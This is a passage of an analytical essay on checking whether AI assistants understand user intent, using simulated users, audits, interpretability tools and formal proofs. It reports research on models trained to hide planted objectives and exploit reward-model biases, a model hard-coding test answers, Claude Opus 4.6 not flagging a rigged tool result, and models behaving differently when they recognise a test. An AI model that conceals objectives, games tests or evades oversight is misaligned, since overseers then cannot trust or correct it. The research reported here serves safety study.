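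Some of Zhou and colleagues' results support this reply. They grouped their customer-service tasks by difficulty and measured how far an agent's success rate with each simulator was from its rate with real people. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. GPT-4o's communication style, though, scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's, while two groups of people compared with each other scored 87.4. GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely overall, but its gap in success rates was larger, at 17.2 points. So a simulator can behave unlike a person and still predict how often an agent succeeds. But a measure on which groups of people differ by 8 points can't show whether a rare failure happens once in 1,000 conversations or once in a million.

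### Measuring the distance

It is much easier to show that the distance is large than that it is small. If an event is more frequent with one kind of user than with another, the distance between them is at least the difference in frequency. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. These averages over three runs are partly noise, but taken at face value they put the two simulators at least 0.089 apart. At least one of the simulators must then be about 0.045 or more away from real users, so the 0.02 in the table is rather optimistic for current simulators.

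To show that the distance is small, developers would have to rule out a large gap for every possible event. They could train a program to tell real conversations from simulated ones. On an equal mix of the two, the best possible program would be right with probability

½ + distance ÷ 2

At a distance of 0.02, that is 51%. But if the developers' program does no better than 51%, they may simply have built a poor one.

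Developers would also need a lot of real conversations. To rule out a user habit that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, they need about 300,000 conversations without it. With that many willing users, they could have tested the assistant directly, without worrying about distance. Recordings do have the advantage that developers can reuse them to check the simulator each time they change the assistant. But people will talk differently to a different assistant, so the recordings gradually go out of date.

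Another approach uses a ratio instead of the distance. If no interaction is more than 5 times as common with real users as with simulated ones, then the real failure rate is at most 5 times the simulated one. After 10,000 clean trials, the bound on the real failure rate is 0.15%, and it keeps falling with more clean trials. The ratio is infinite for the red binder, which simulated users never mention. Developers who want this kind of guarantee should therefore make their simulated users odder and more varied than real ones, so that nearly everything a real user might do happens at least occasionally in the test. They would still need to show that the ratio holds, which is hard for the same reasons.

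### Training and testing with the same simulator

Worst cases become more likely when the same simulator is used for both training and testing. For example, a simulated office worker might always mention the contracts she wants to keep. An assistant trained with her can learn to delete whatever she doesn't mention, and this rule will never fail in a test with the same simulated worker. It will fail when a real office worker forgets to mention a contract she wants to keep. Training removes the mistakes that show up with the simulator and leaves the others, so the remaining failures are concentrated where simulated and real users differ.

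Machine-learning developers normally guard against overfitting by testing on examples kept out of training. Here that would show whether the assistant had memorised particular folders. It wouldn't reveal a mistake present in all the simulator's answers, because the held-out answers contain it too. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained through role-play did very well with the simulator used in training and much worse with a more realistic one.

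Testing with a different simulator is therefore worthwhile, but two language models trained on much the same text are likely to share faults such as excessive cooperation. The problem gets worse if a simulated user also grades the assistant. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall quality higher by 18%.

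Developers can create a similar circle without noticing, by testing one version after another until one passes. A version with a true failure rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a mistake. If the developers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

They then release that version with a clean record that is due to luck. Running new trials on the final version would correct this, but it wouldn't reveal the simulator's own errors. That is another reason to hold back some real people's answers for the final test.

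### The argument about context change

In the 2013 discussion that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee for more samples from the same distribution. Steinhardt answered that any working system must already cope with change, and they then argued about how far this ability extends.

Steinhardt's model of a robust system was the human brain. Hardly any of its decisions come from a single place, and if someone cuts out a part, the rest keeps working. He found it implausible that such a system would give good results 10,000 times and then suggest something terrible. Yudkowsky agreed that a system whose parts can each tolerate some damage will also withstand some things nobody planned for. But he pointed out that human brains evolved in one environment and now have to deal with another, which contains high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt replied that people don't malfunction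 all that badly.

Both are right about people, who manage modern life fairly well but also overeat. The comparison suggests that a system copes well with new versions of familiar changes, but less well with changes to something that had always stayed the same. An assistant that has worked in many offices will probably cope with new file formats and a new manager. But suppose the firm's nightly backup ran in every trial, so no deletion was ever final. The first time the backup is off, the developers can infer little from the assistant's record about how careful it will be. Yudkowsky expected a move to superintelligence to change many previously constant things at once, including the AI's own code.

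He also doubted that anyone could calculate a 90% chance that a superintelligence would work. If they could, he argued, a little more effort should raise it to 99.99999%. The rule of three shows why his doubt is reasonable. Thirty trials without a failure are enough to support a claim of 90% reliability, and 30 million are enough for 99.99999%, which is feasible in simulation. If developers can't get past 90% however many trials they run, the limit must come from the difference between the trials and reality.

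Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a probe to Mars, for which engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. He thought statistical testing would be less useful for a superintelligence because the change of context would be so great. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because the probe's engineers could rely on a very restricted environment, and "space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff". An office is harder to restrict, but developers can still keep real conditions closer to the tested ones by restricting the assistant, for instance by letting it work only in folders that have a current backup.

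Yudkowsky said that the changes in an ordinary office and the change to superintelligence are similar problems at a fundamental level, "which is why there's any hope whatsoever".

### Generalising without room for mistakes

Some tests are too dangerous to run. In an essay on controlling the motivations of advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI on *safe inputs*, where bad behaviour does limited damage, but they also need it to behave well on *dangerous inputs*, where it has a real opportunity to escape human control. They can't check this directly, because if the AI takes that opportunity, they may not get a second try.

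Carlsmith lists five things that make this harder. Developers may be unable to tell whether the AI's behaviour was good, even on safe inputs. They may recognise bad behaviour but fail to train it away. They can't test the AI in some situations, even safe ones, such as a world where somebody has already cured cancer. The AI may actively work against the tests. Nobody can yet see clearly how it reaches its decisions.

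He doesn't think any of this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though his friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the Moon without being able to rehearse the whole mission. An AI only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every conceivable one. A first success would be some evidence that the method works, though each later step to a more capable system is a new risk. More capable systems also leave testers fewer safe inputs, and a superintelligence that is very good at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

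The project files are a mild case by comparison. If the assistant loses one firm's contracts, its developers can apologise, correct it and try again, although the firm can't. Developers have no such room for mistakes with an agent that runs backups for thousands of firms and could destroy all those backups in one night.

Simulation might help with this problem by making a dangerous input safe to test. Developers can give the agent a convincing copy of those backups and see whether it destroys the copy. Carlsmith is optimistic about this sort of behavioural research because developers can run far more experiments on an AI than psychologists can run on people. He imagines a button that developers could press after every change to get a summary of an AI's behaviour on all the inputs available for testing. But the summary could cover only inputs that are safe to test. A copied backup is safe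 only because nothing real depends on it, and an agent might behave differently if it noticed that.

### Broader training

Another reply is to make the training cover more of the situations the AI will meet. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* starts from the observation that some new situations are further from the training examples than others, and illustrates this with forks. If a neural network has learned to recognise forks with three and five tines, a fork with four tines is new to it but falls between examples it has seen. A fork with six tines lies just outside those examples. A wooden fork with two tines, lit from behind and seen from below through a glass table, lies far outside them.

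The same applies to folders. An assistant trained on folders of 100 and 10,000 files will probably manage one with 1,000, but a folder with a million is riskier. The equivalent of the wooden fork is a contract that exists only as a photograph of a handwritten page, in a folder of holiday pictures.

According to the post, developers can broaden training by adding new kinds of decision, such as whether to help a user who argues persuasively that the AI should copy itself out of its developer's control. They can also vary details that shouldn't matter, so that the AI learns to ignore them. The post cites CAD2RL, a 2016 project in which researchers trained a flying robot entirely in simulation. Widely varying the walls, lighting and furniture greatly improved its flying in the real world, and no simulated room had to look exactly like a real one. This is an encouraging precedent for simulated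 users, who might also be more useful if they varied widely than if they all resembled the average person.

The post expresses less confidence about goals than about forks. Training an AI to reach the right conclusions about its own goals could backfire if the rest of its training conflicts with them, because a system that reasons well might work out that the conclusions were wrong. It also acknowledges that broader training doesn't directly address the worry that a system will develop its own goals during training, and that nobody knows how much it would help overall. Broader training also requires someone to think of what to vary. Developers can easily vary the number of files in a folder, but they could add the red binder only if they already knew about it.

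### A short test instead of a long one

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a test with only a few questions, which they compare to a driving test. They call a robot's policy aligned to within ε if, from any starting situation, following it leaves the human at most ε worse off than the best possible policy would:

value of the best policy − value of the robot's policy ≤ ε, in every situation

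A short test is possible if the robot always acts to maximise a single reward function that is a weighted sum of features the human also uses. Each answer then rules out many possible sets of weights.

Suppose an assistant's reward is w₁ for every gigabyte it frees plus w₂ for every contract it loses, and the developers want to be sure that it would never give up a contract for 40 gigabytes. Two questions are enough:

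1. Would it rather free a gigabyte of unwanted drafts or do nothing? Freeing the gigabyte means that w₁ > 0.
2. Would it rather leave a folder alone, or free 40 gigabytes and lose a contract? Leaving it alone means that 40w₁ + w₂ < 0.

The developers don't have to ask about 30 gigabytes. If w₁ is positive, 30w₁ + w₂ is even smaller, so the assistant must refuse that too. Brown and colleagues list all such conditions for a task, discard those that follow from the others, and turn the rest into questions. In a small simulated world where a robot had to reach a goal without entering the water, two questions were enough to check any robot that met the assumptions.

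They also tried the method on a driving simulator, where they inferred the human's preferences from comparisons between pairs of manoeuvres. With a synthetic human, the best tests correctly classified every candidate reward function as aligned or not, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, a test was right 72% of the time. The pilot was small, but it is another case where a method that worked perfectly with simulated preferences did much worse with real ones.

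A theoretical result in the paper bears on the problem that Skalse and Abate described, in which reward functions that fit the same behaviour lead to different behaviour in a new environment. If the testers can build any environment and read off the robot's entire policy there, two environments are enough to verify the robot in all others with the same situations and the same human reward function. Learning the robot's reward function exactly would take more queries, so checking an AI can be easier than working out its goals.

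The method needs six questions where the rule of three needs millions because it assumes that the robot is consistent. If an assistant working in one folder refuses to trade a contract for 40 gigabytes, the method assumes it will refuse everywhere. That is a large assumption for a language model, whose choices can change with the wording of a request. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible when testers can only watch what a robot does, since the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation.

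The shared features are just as important. If the assistant's reward depends on whether a file is in a subfolder named "Legal", but the testers assume it depends on whether the file is a legal record, they may misread the assistant's correct answers. Brown and colleagues regard shared features as their biggest assumption. They suggest that robots could learn to notice when they lack a feature and ask for it, and that a test might still be useful if the features matched only roughly.

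### Watching the assistant in a sandbox

An older proposal is to let the AI act freely in a closed simulation and see what it does. In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard suggested learning a model of the real world, including people, and running proposed AI designs inside it. Designers would explore the recorded results on screen, much as meteorologists explore a weather forecast. The simulation would show the future that the AI *expected* to bring about, and so reveal what it was aiming for. Hibbard didn't claim that it would predict the actual future correctly.

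This makes the test different from counting failures. If an assistant planned to hide its mistakes from its user, designers might see this in a single recording, even if the plan would never have worked on a real person.

Hibbard recognised that the AI might know it was in a simulation and try to influence the people watching, for instance by offering to work for them in the real world. He therefore proposed that nobody look at the results until the run was over, and that the AI's goal refer only to the simulated world and assign no value to anything after the run ends. People would then see any offer only after the AI could no longer gain from it. He called these issues subtle and didn't claim to have resolved them. He thought the greatest risk was that users might be tempted to let the AI act for them in the real world.

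A commenter on the forum post *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* applies a similar idea to DWIM ("do what I mean"). The commenter imagines a well-secured sandbox where an AI serves a fake operator in a simulated world while researchers watch without taking part, and asks in what ways the AI does what the simulated human means. The post argues that an AI already close enough to sharing its creators' aims will correct its remaining faults. Its author replied that such an AI should come to do what its operator means *and check*, even if nobody had programmed it to. Researchers could test that prediction by having the fake operator give an ambiguous order to clear out a folder and seeing whether the AI asks before deleting anything she can't recover.

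Such a test depends on the AI treating the fake operator as it would a real one, and there is evidence that current models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently when they do. This problem also undermines large-scale testing, because the total variation distance measures how well the best possible observer could tell simulated interactions from real ones. If an assistant can tell them apart 75% of the time on an equal mix, the distance is at least 0.5, and the guarantee for real users is no better than 50%, however many simulated tests the assistant passes. The assistant may behave differently without intending to deceive, because it has learned to take more care when a task looks like a test.

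### When users stop checking

The office worker may still catch mistakes the tests miss if she reads the deletion list. Arbital warns of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which an AI is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong, and its user has stopped expecting mistakes. She might be tempted to skip this check when the AI is right 99% of the time, although skipping it would be safe only at something like 99.999999%.

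With invented numbers, a better assistant can even leave her worse off. Suppose that one list in ten contains a serious mistake. She has learned to read carefully and catches 95% of them, so the share of lists that do damage is

10% × 5% = 0.5%

After an update, only one list in a hundred contains a mistake. She now finds so few that she starts to skim, and catches only 20%:

1% × 80% = 0.8%

The new assistant makes a tenth as many mistakes as the old one, but more of them go unnoticed. If she stopped reading the lists altogether, the new assistant would have to be right 99.5% of the time to do as well as the old one did with a careful reader.

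She gets little warning from her own experience. If she uses the updated assistant once a week, she has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes in the first 50 weeks. She will probably take 50 weeks without a mistake as proof that it is reliable, but by the rule of three, they only rule out failure rates above about 6%.

The developers could keep her alert by occasionally adding to the list a file she would certainly want to keep, and making sure it is never actually deleted. This would also measure how closely she reads. If she lets eight out of ten such files through, she probably catches only a fifth of the assistant's real mistakes, so a month without corrections is poor evidence that it made none. But she may dislike the extra work, and she may learn to spot the planted files without getting better at noticing real mistakes.

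It would be safer not to depend on her attention. The assistant could move files to an archive that it cannot empty, and the firm could keep them there for a fixed period, longer than it usually takes someone to notice that a contract is missing.

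## Inspecting or proving the learning step

An archive limits the damage when the assistant misunderstands the office worker, but it doesn't show whether the assistant understands her. Counting mistakes doesn't fully settle that either, because an intent model that protects legal records and one that protects anything in a subfolder named "Legal" can pass the same tests. Developers could try to inspect the trained system to see which model it contains, or try to prove that the learning step must have produced the right one.

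### The 2013 dispute over transparency

In the 2013 meeting with MIRI, whose transcript Open Philanthropy (2014) also hosts, Amodei expected developers to have tools for printing out an AI's internal state. Yudkowsky challenged this idea with an example in which people ask an AI for code to run a protein facility that will cure malaria, and the code also contains the seed of a small second AI. The first AI doesn't hide this, but its explanation is too hard to follow, and the dangerous part is labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator".

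Amodei answered that an AI and a protein facility are obviously different kinds of thing, and that a printout of the AI's predictions would show the future going differently with the extra component than without it, which people would notice. Yudkowsky agreed that this could work, unless somebody had, as a safety measure, stopped the AI from predicting more than a year ahead.

Yudkowsky and Amodei disagreed mainly about how readable the printout would be. Yudkowsky imagined picking one of the millions of goals an AI had pursued that day and finding gibberish. He thought an English translation would run to five pages because it would have to explain all the AI's concepts, and that the AI might have to produce it, for reasons of its own. Amodei pointed to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose search anyone could summarise by listing the moves and replies it rated most important. Yudkowsky said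 that if friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei called this the "linchpin point" of the debate.

Yudkowsky also predicted that developers would look for algorithms that work, try to understand them afterwards, and use them even if understanding them proved hard. Steinhardt thought that finding a working algorithm and understanding it were more closely linked, since nobody can debug a program without some idea of what it is doing. Language models have mostly followed Yudkowsky's pattern, with millions of people using them before anyone could read much of what went on inside. But researchers can now get partial descriptions in English of what happens inside the models, which is closer to what Amodei had in mind.

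### Searching for a planted objective

One way to test inspection is to plant a hidden objective in a model and see whether investigators find it, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in the automatic judges that score AI answers, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to be pursuing high scores in general. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

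Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is encouraging for the simulated-human proposal, because developers would have the same access to their own assistant. However, the successful teams could search training data that contained the invented documents, while the assistant's training data would contain no document describing the assistant as having learned to protect a folder name.

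*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and extra training to keep it from disclosing that behaviour. The investigator was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour, which is a lenient standard.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, without reading the model's internal activity. Tools that did read this activity helped with some models. In one case, a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks the activity down into labelled features, raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. But on models with the more effective training against confession,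 the investigator did slightly worse with such tools than with conversation alone.

The investigator sometimes missed evidence that was available. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

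These rates show how little a clean audit proves. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their assistant has a serious hidden flaw, and suppose an audit never reports a flaw that isn't there. If it finds real flaws 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

Audits of the hardest group of models in AuditBench succeeded 22.2% of the time on average. At that rate, an audit that found nothing would lower the chance that a model had a hidden behaviour only to 8%. A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than a natural one, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, because narrow training leaves readable traces.

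### Reading activity in English

The nearest thing yet to Amodei's printout is the *natural language autoencoder*. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and for each word or part of a word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model to put these numbers into words:

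1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction closer to the original.

The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation should mention what the activation represents. The score is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

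A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. In one case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool's result was different. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate method confirmed this. References to deception appeared only when it gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. Developers would like to draw the same distinction when an assistant wrongly tells the office worker that her archive is complete.

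Another experiment tested whether the descriptions capture anything the model uses. Users asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. With this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

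The method also detected signs that a model suspected it was being tested, even when it had not written this. Developers could use these readings to discard trials in which the assistant had recognised that the office worker was simulated. However, nobody can check the readings against what the model "really" believed.

The main weakness is that many of the descriptions' claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme are right more often than specific ones, and they advise readers to look for themes that recur over several words. That advice doesn't help much with the office worker's contract, because the theme "a legal document that should be kept" fits both intent models. The models differ in whether the assistant relies on the file's contents or the folder's name, and the tool is least reliable on that kind of detail.

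A description can score well on reconstruction and still be false. In an experiment reported in a forum post, researchers started one autoencoder from deliberately false descriptions and another from sensible ones. After training, the two autoencoders had similar reconstruction scores, 0.68 and 0.70, but an AI judge found 0.7% of the first one's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The experiment used a small, dated model, and the post reports much higher figures for Anthropic's tool, 64% for claims about themes and 24% for details.

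Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers. In one of the tests, they gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of the model's internal activity revealed the fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". Results varied too much between training runs for this test to rank different versions of the autoencoder.

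On other tests, Bazzani and Mossing found that the descriptions brought out knowledge the model couldn't report directly. Qwen3-8B was better at naming an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activity than from the essay. Every score rose over the first 100 rounds of training, but then some fell while the reconstructions kept improving. The training goal rewards whatever helps rebuild an activation, which would include copying out the original text.

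### Predicting what a change would do

To tell the two intent models apart, developers need to know whether the assistant would still keep the contract if the file were outside the "Legal" subfolder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's activity helps answer questions like this.

Researchers had an AI look for odd behaviour in a model's replies, edit the prompt, and measure how often the behaviour then occurred. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating AI renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic, much as the assistant may rely on the name of a folder.

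Another AI then read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions. This held for both models studied and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When the feature did cause the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included that causal link only 0.6% of the time.

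Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activity but not alter it, so the result isn't evidence against experiments that do alter it, like the one with odd and even numbers. The result also matters little for an ordinary folder, because developers can move the contract in a simulation and see what happens. Inspection would be most valuable where developers can't safely run the experiment, as with an agent that could destroy the backups of thousands of firms. There is no evidence yet that these tools predict what a model would do in those cases.

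Training a model to make the predictions itself worked better. After learning from the results of many such experiments, models got better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on. Developers might therefore train the assistant to answer questions about itself, but they would find it hard to know whether its answers are true when nobody can check them.

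### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The owners would see nothing wrong, but the AI may know about the theft, because it has to understand what happened to predict what the camera will show.

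So they train a *reporter*, a program that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and at least two reporters would fit all of those answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI internally represents, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence. When the thief uses the picture, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

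More examples of the same kind won't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. If the AI thinks in concepts very unlike its owners', translation could be more complicated than simulating a person, as in Yudkowsky's five-page explanation. The owners therefore can't assume that the direct translator is simpler and that training will favour it. Christiano and his co-authors considered many training methods and, for each one, described a case in which it would fail. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so these failures don't show that ordinary training will usually produce a human simulator.

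Experiments suggest that researchers can often get knowledge out of a model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it, for instance that the user was a woman. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue. But the researchers knew when they had found the right secret because they had chosen it themselves, while the owners of the diamond wouldn't know whether the answer they extracted was right.

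### The same problem with intent

Suppose the reporter has to answer "Does she mean this file to go?" One reporter states what the office worker means. Another predicts what the simulated worker would reply and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every file that she judges correctly.

The training data favours a reporter that predicts the simulated worker's replies over one that states her intent. Suppose that in 4 of 1,000 training folders she overlooks a contract and approves its deletion. A reporter that states her intent disagrees with her recorded answer in those 4 cases, while one that predicts her replies matches all 1,000. A perfectly faithful simulation wouldn't remove the difference, since real workers overlook contracts too.

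The proposal also makes the simulated worker's replies easy to predict. The simulated worker is already a program that computes what a worker would say. If the assistant is built on the same language model, it may contain most of that program before training starts.

Simulation gives developers a partial solution that the owners of the diamond lack, because developers put everything in the simulated folder and so know what it contains. They can tell the simulated worker that line 312 is a signed contract and ask her again, so her answer no longer depends on whether she noticed it. This corrects mistakes about facts, but it doesn't show whether a well-informed answer expresses a preference or a bias, which can't be determined from choices alone.

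Developers could also give the simulated worker a goal and train the reporter to state that goal, whatever she replies. The reporter would then have examples in which her reply differs from her intent. But the training would cover only goals that developers had written down. The reporter might learn to report what a developer would have written about the case, which would also fit all the data.

Harris and colleagues tested a different approach. They described the judge in each training example and later asked for the behaviour that would suit a better judge. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's one-digit sum was correct. Correctly rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point. Accepting it earned s points, where s measured how much the judge liked agreement and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If those values were spread evenly, agreeing with every user earned the same on average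 as checking the sums.

During training, one group of models saw a label stating how much the judge liked agreement. The researchers then tested these models with a label they hadn't seen in training, for a judge who gave no credit for agreement. They accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Results varied widely between training runs, with the method working in six of nine and failing in the other three.

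In the office worker example, developers could label some simulated workers as reading one page of the deletion list and others as reading half of it. Then they could ask the assistant to act for a worker who reads every line and understands what it means. Nobody has tried this. The assistant would have to extend the pattern beyond every worker in its training data, and increasing attention to the list doesn't indicate what an attentive worker would want.

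### Three theorems

A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including those nobody tested. Developers could try to prove at least three different things about the learning step:

| Theorem | What developers must state formally | How it can be true while the assistant deletes a contract she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation: the program carries out its inference rule correctly | The rule | The rule has the wrong inputs or doesn't suit real people |
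| Conditional inference: the conclusion is right if certain assumptions about people hold | How people's wants lead to their choices | Real people don't fit the assumptions |
| Intent: the AI's actions match what real users mean | What each user means in each situation | It can't be, if the statement is right |

Proving an implementation theorem is feasible for a program of moderate size. In the earlier example, a user keeps three backups, which raises the probability that she wants safekeeping from 50% to 77%. A proof could guarantee that the program always does this calculation correctly, but not that people who want safekeeping really keep 90% of their backups.

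Lang and Forré's inference theorem about judges whose beliefs vary enough is conditional. Its proof is sound, but only evidence about people can show whether the conditions hold. Such proofs are still useful because they specify exactly what developers should check.

The intent theorem would have to look something like this:

for every user u and situation s, the AI's action in s is one of the actions acceptable to u in s

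The theorem needs a definition of "acceptable", and the learning step exists because nobody can write one. Developers could use the intent model as the definition, but then the theorem would show only that the assistant obeys its intent model. That would be equally true if the model protected folder names. Developers who had an independent, correct definition could complete the theorem, but they could also give that definition directly to the assistant and wouldn't need to learn anything from simulated humans.

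Developers can still prove less ambitious statements that don't mention what anyone means, such as "the assistant never permanently deletes a file". A small program between the assistant and the disk could turn every deletion into a move to the archive, and developers could prove things about that program without knowing anything about the model that sends it requests.

### Verifying the scientist

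In an early forum discussion, a former software tester asked how anyone could confirm that an AI had correctly worked out human values from brain scans. If the AI told him that he wanted something terrible and he denied it, he couldn't tell whether it knew him better than he knew himself or had a bug.

Another participant replied that there should be strong theoretical reasons to believe the AI is correct, with tests only where possible. The tester took this to mean that developers would program the AI to be a good scientist. Such a program might be simple enough to prove correct, because people understand scientific reasoning well enough to specify it. The AI would then design its own experiments on people, and its developers would only need to spot-check the results. He thought this was a pretty good argument. The other participant called it much closer to the truth, but doubted that "scientist"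 was the right word and said that nobody yet knew what kind of system could fill that role.

The plan works for questions that experiments can settle. A verified scientist could find out how often office workers overlook contracts, or whether they notice an archive button. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to any scientist, however good, so the specification would have to include an assumption about which actions are mistakes. Spot-checks of the scientist's predictions wouldn't show that this assumption was wrong, since the alternatives predict the same behaviour.

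Someone in the forum discussion raised a second objection, asking whether it makes sense to prove a network of learned beliefs correct. One can prove things about the learning algorithm, but it is less clear whether one can do so for the values it has learned. This is a bigger problem now than it was then, because the algorithm that trains a language model is short and nearly everything the model has learned about people is stored in billions of numbers.

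Yudkowsky had a similar division in mind in 2013. He wanted to prove theorems about the AI's reasoning processes, rather than describe the outside world in logic and prove theorems about that, because the world is uncertain and lacks the structure for such proofs. Transistors have that structure, he noted, which is why chip designers use proofs more and more. Muehlhauser compared this with existing safety-critical software, where engineers verify the core of a decision-making program but "can't formally verify against the universe".

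Even this was optimistic, and Yudkowsky kept lowering the target as he spoke. One would like to prove that the AI updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but the full calculation is intractable. One might prove that it approximates the rule, though probably not that either. What he most wanted was to avoid a fresh chance of error each time the AI modified itself. If each change had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes unharmed would be

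0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A proof that every permitted change preserves the goals would remove this accumulating risk, but the changes would preserve a mistaken intent model as reliably as a correct one.

### Rice's theorem

Some people argue that proofs about advanced AI are impossible in principle, usually citing a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. It shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no checker can correctly sort all possible programs into those that delete files and those that never do.

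A program might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete the archive if it finds one. Mathematicians believe there is no such number but haven't proved it, so nobody can certify the program as safe. Developers can refuse to run it. Rice's theorem allows a checker that approves only programs with a valid proof of safety, though such a checker will reject some harmless programs. The small program that redirects deletions to the archive can pass easily if its author wrote it with the proof in mind.

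Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but that people could assemble AIs from operations already proven to be aligned. The difficulty then lies in proving that those operations are aligned, which would require a formal account of alignment.

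A language model that reads at most 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a finite number of possible inputs. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out verifying it, since a checker could in principle try every input. But there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, far too many to try in practice. A useful proof would have to cover many at once by relying on some structure in the learned numbers, and training doesn't aim to produce such structure.

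### Guaranteed Safe AI

The best-known programme for proofs about AI starts from a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect what happens. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a forbidden outcome is below one in a million.

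The verifier can examine a proposed plan without knowing how a language model came up with it. For the project files, the world model would cover the disk, the backup system and the people who use them. A specification might require that anyone can restore any deleted file for seven years.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. A guarantee about the real world is only as reliable as the model it is based on, and nobody has accurate enough models or measurements for threats that involve biology or human society. He doubts that advances in AI will close this gap soon.

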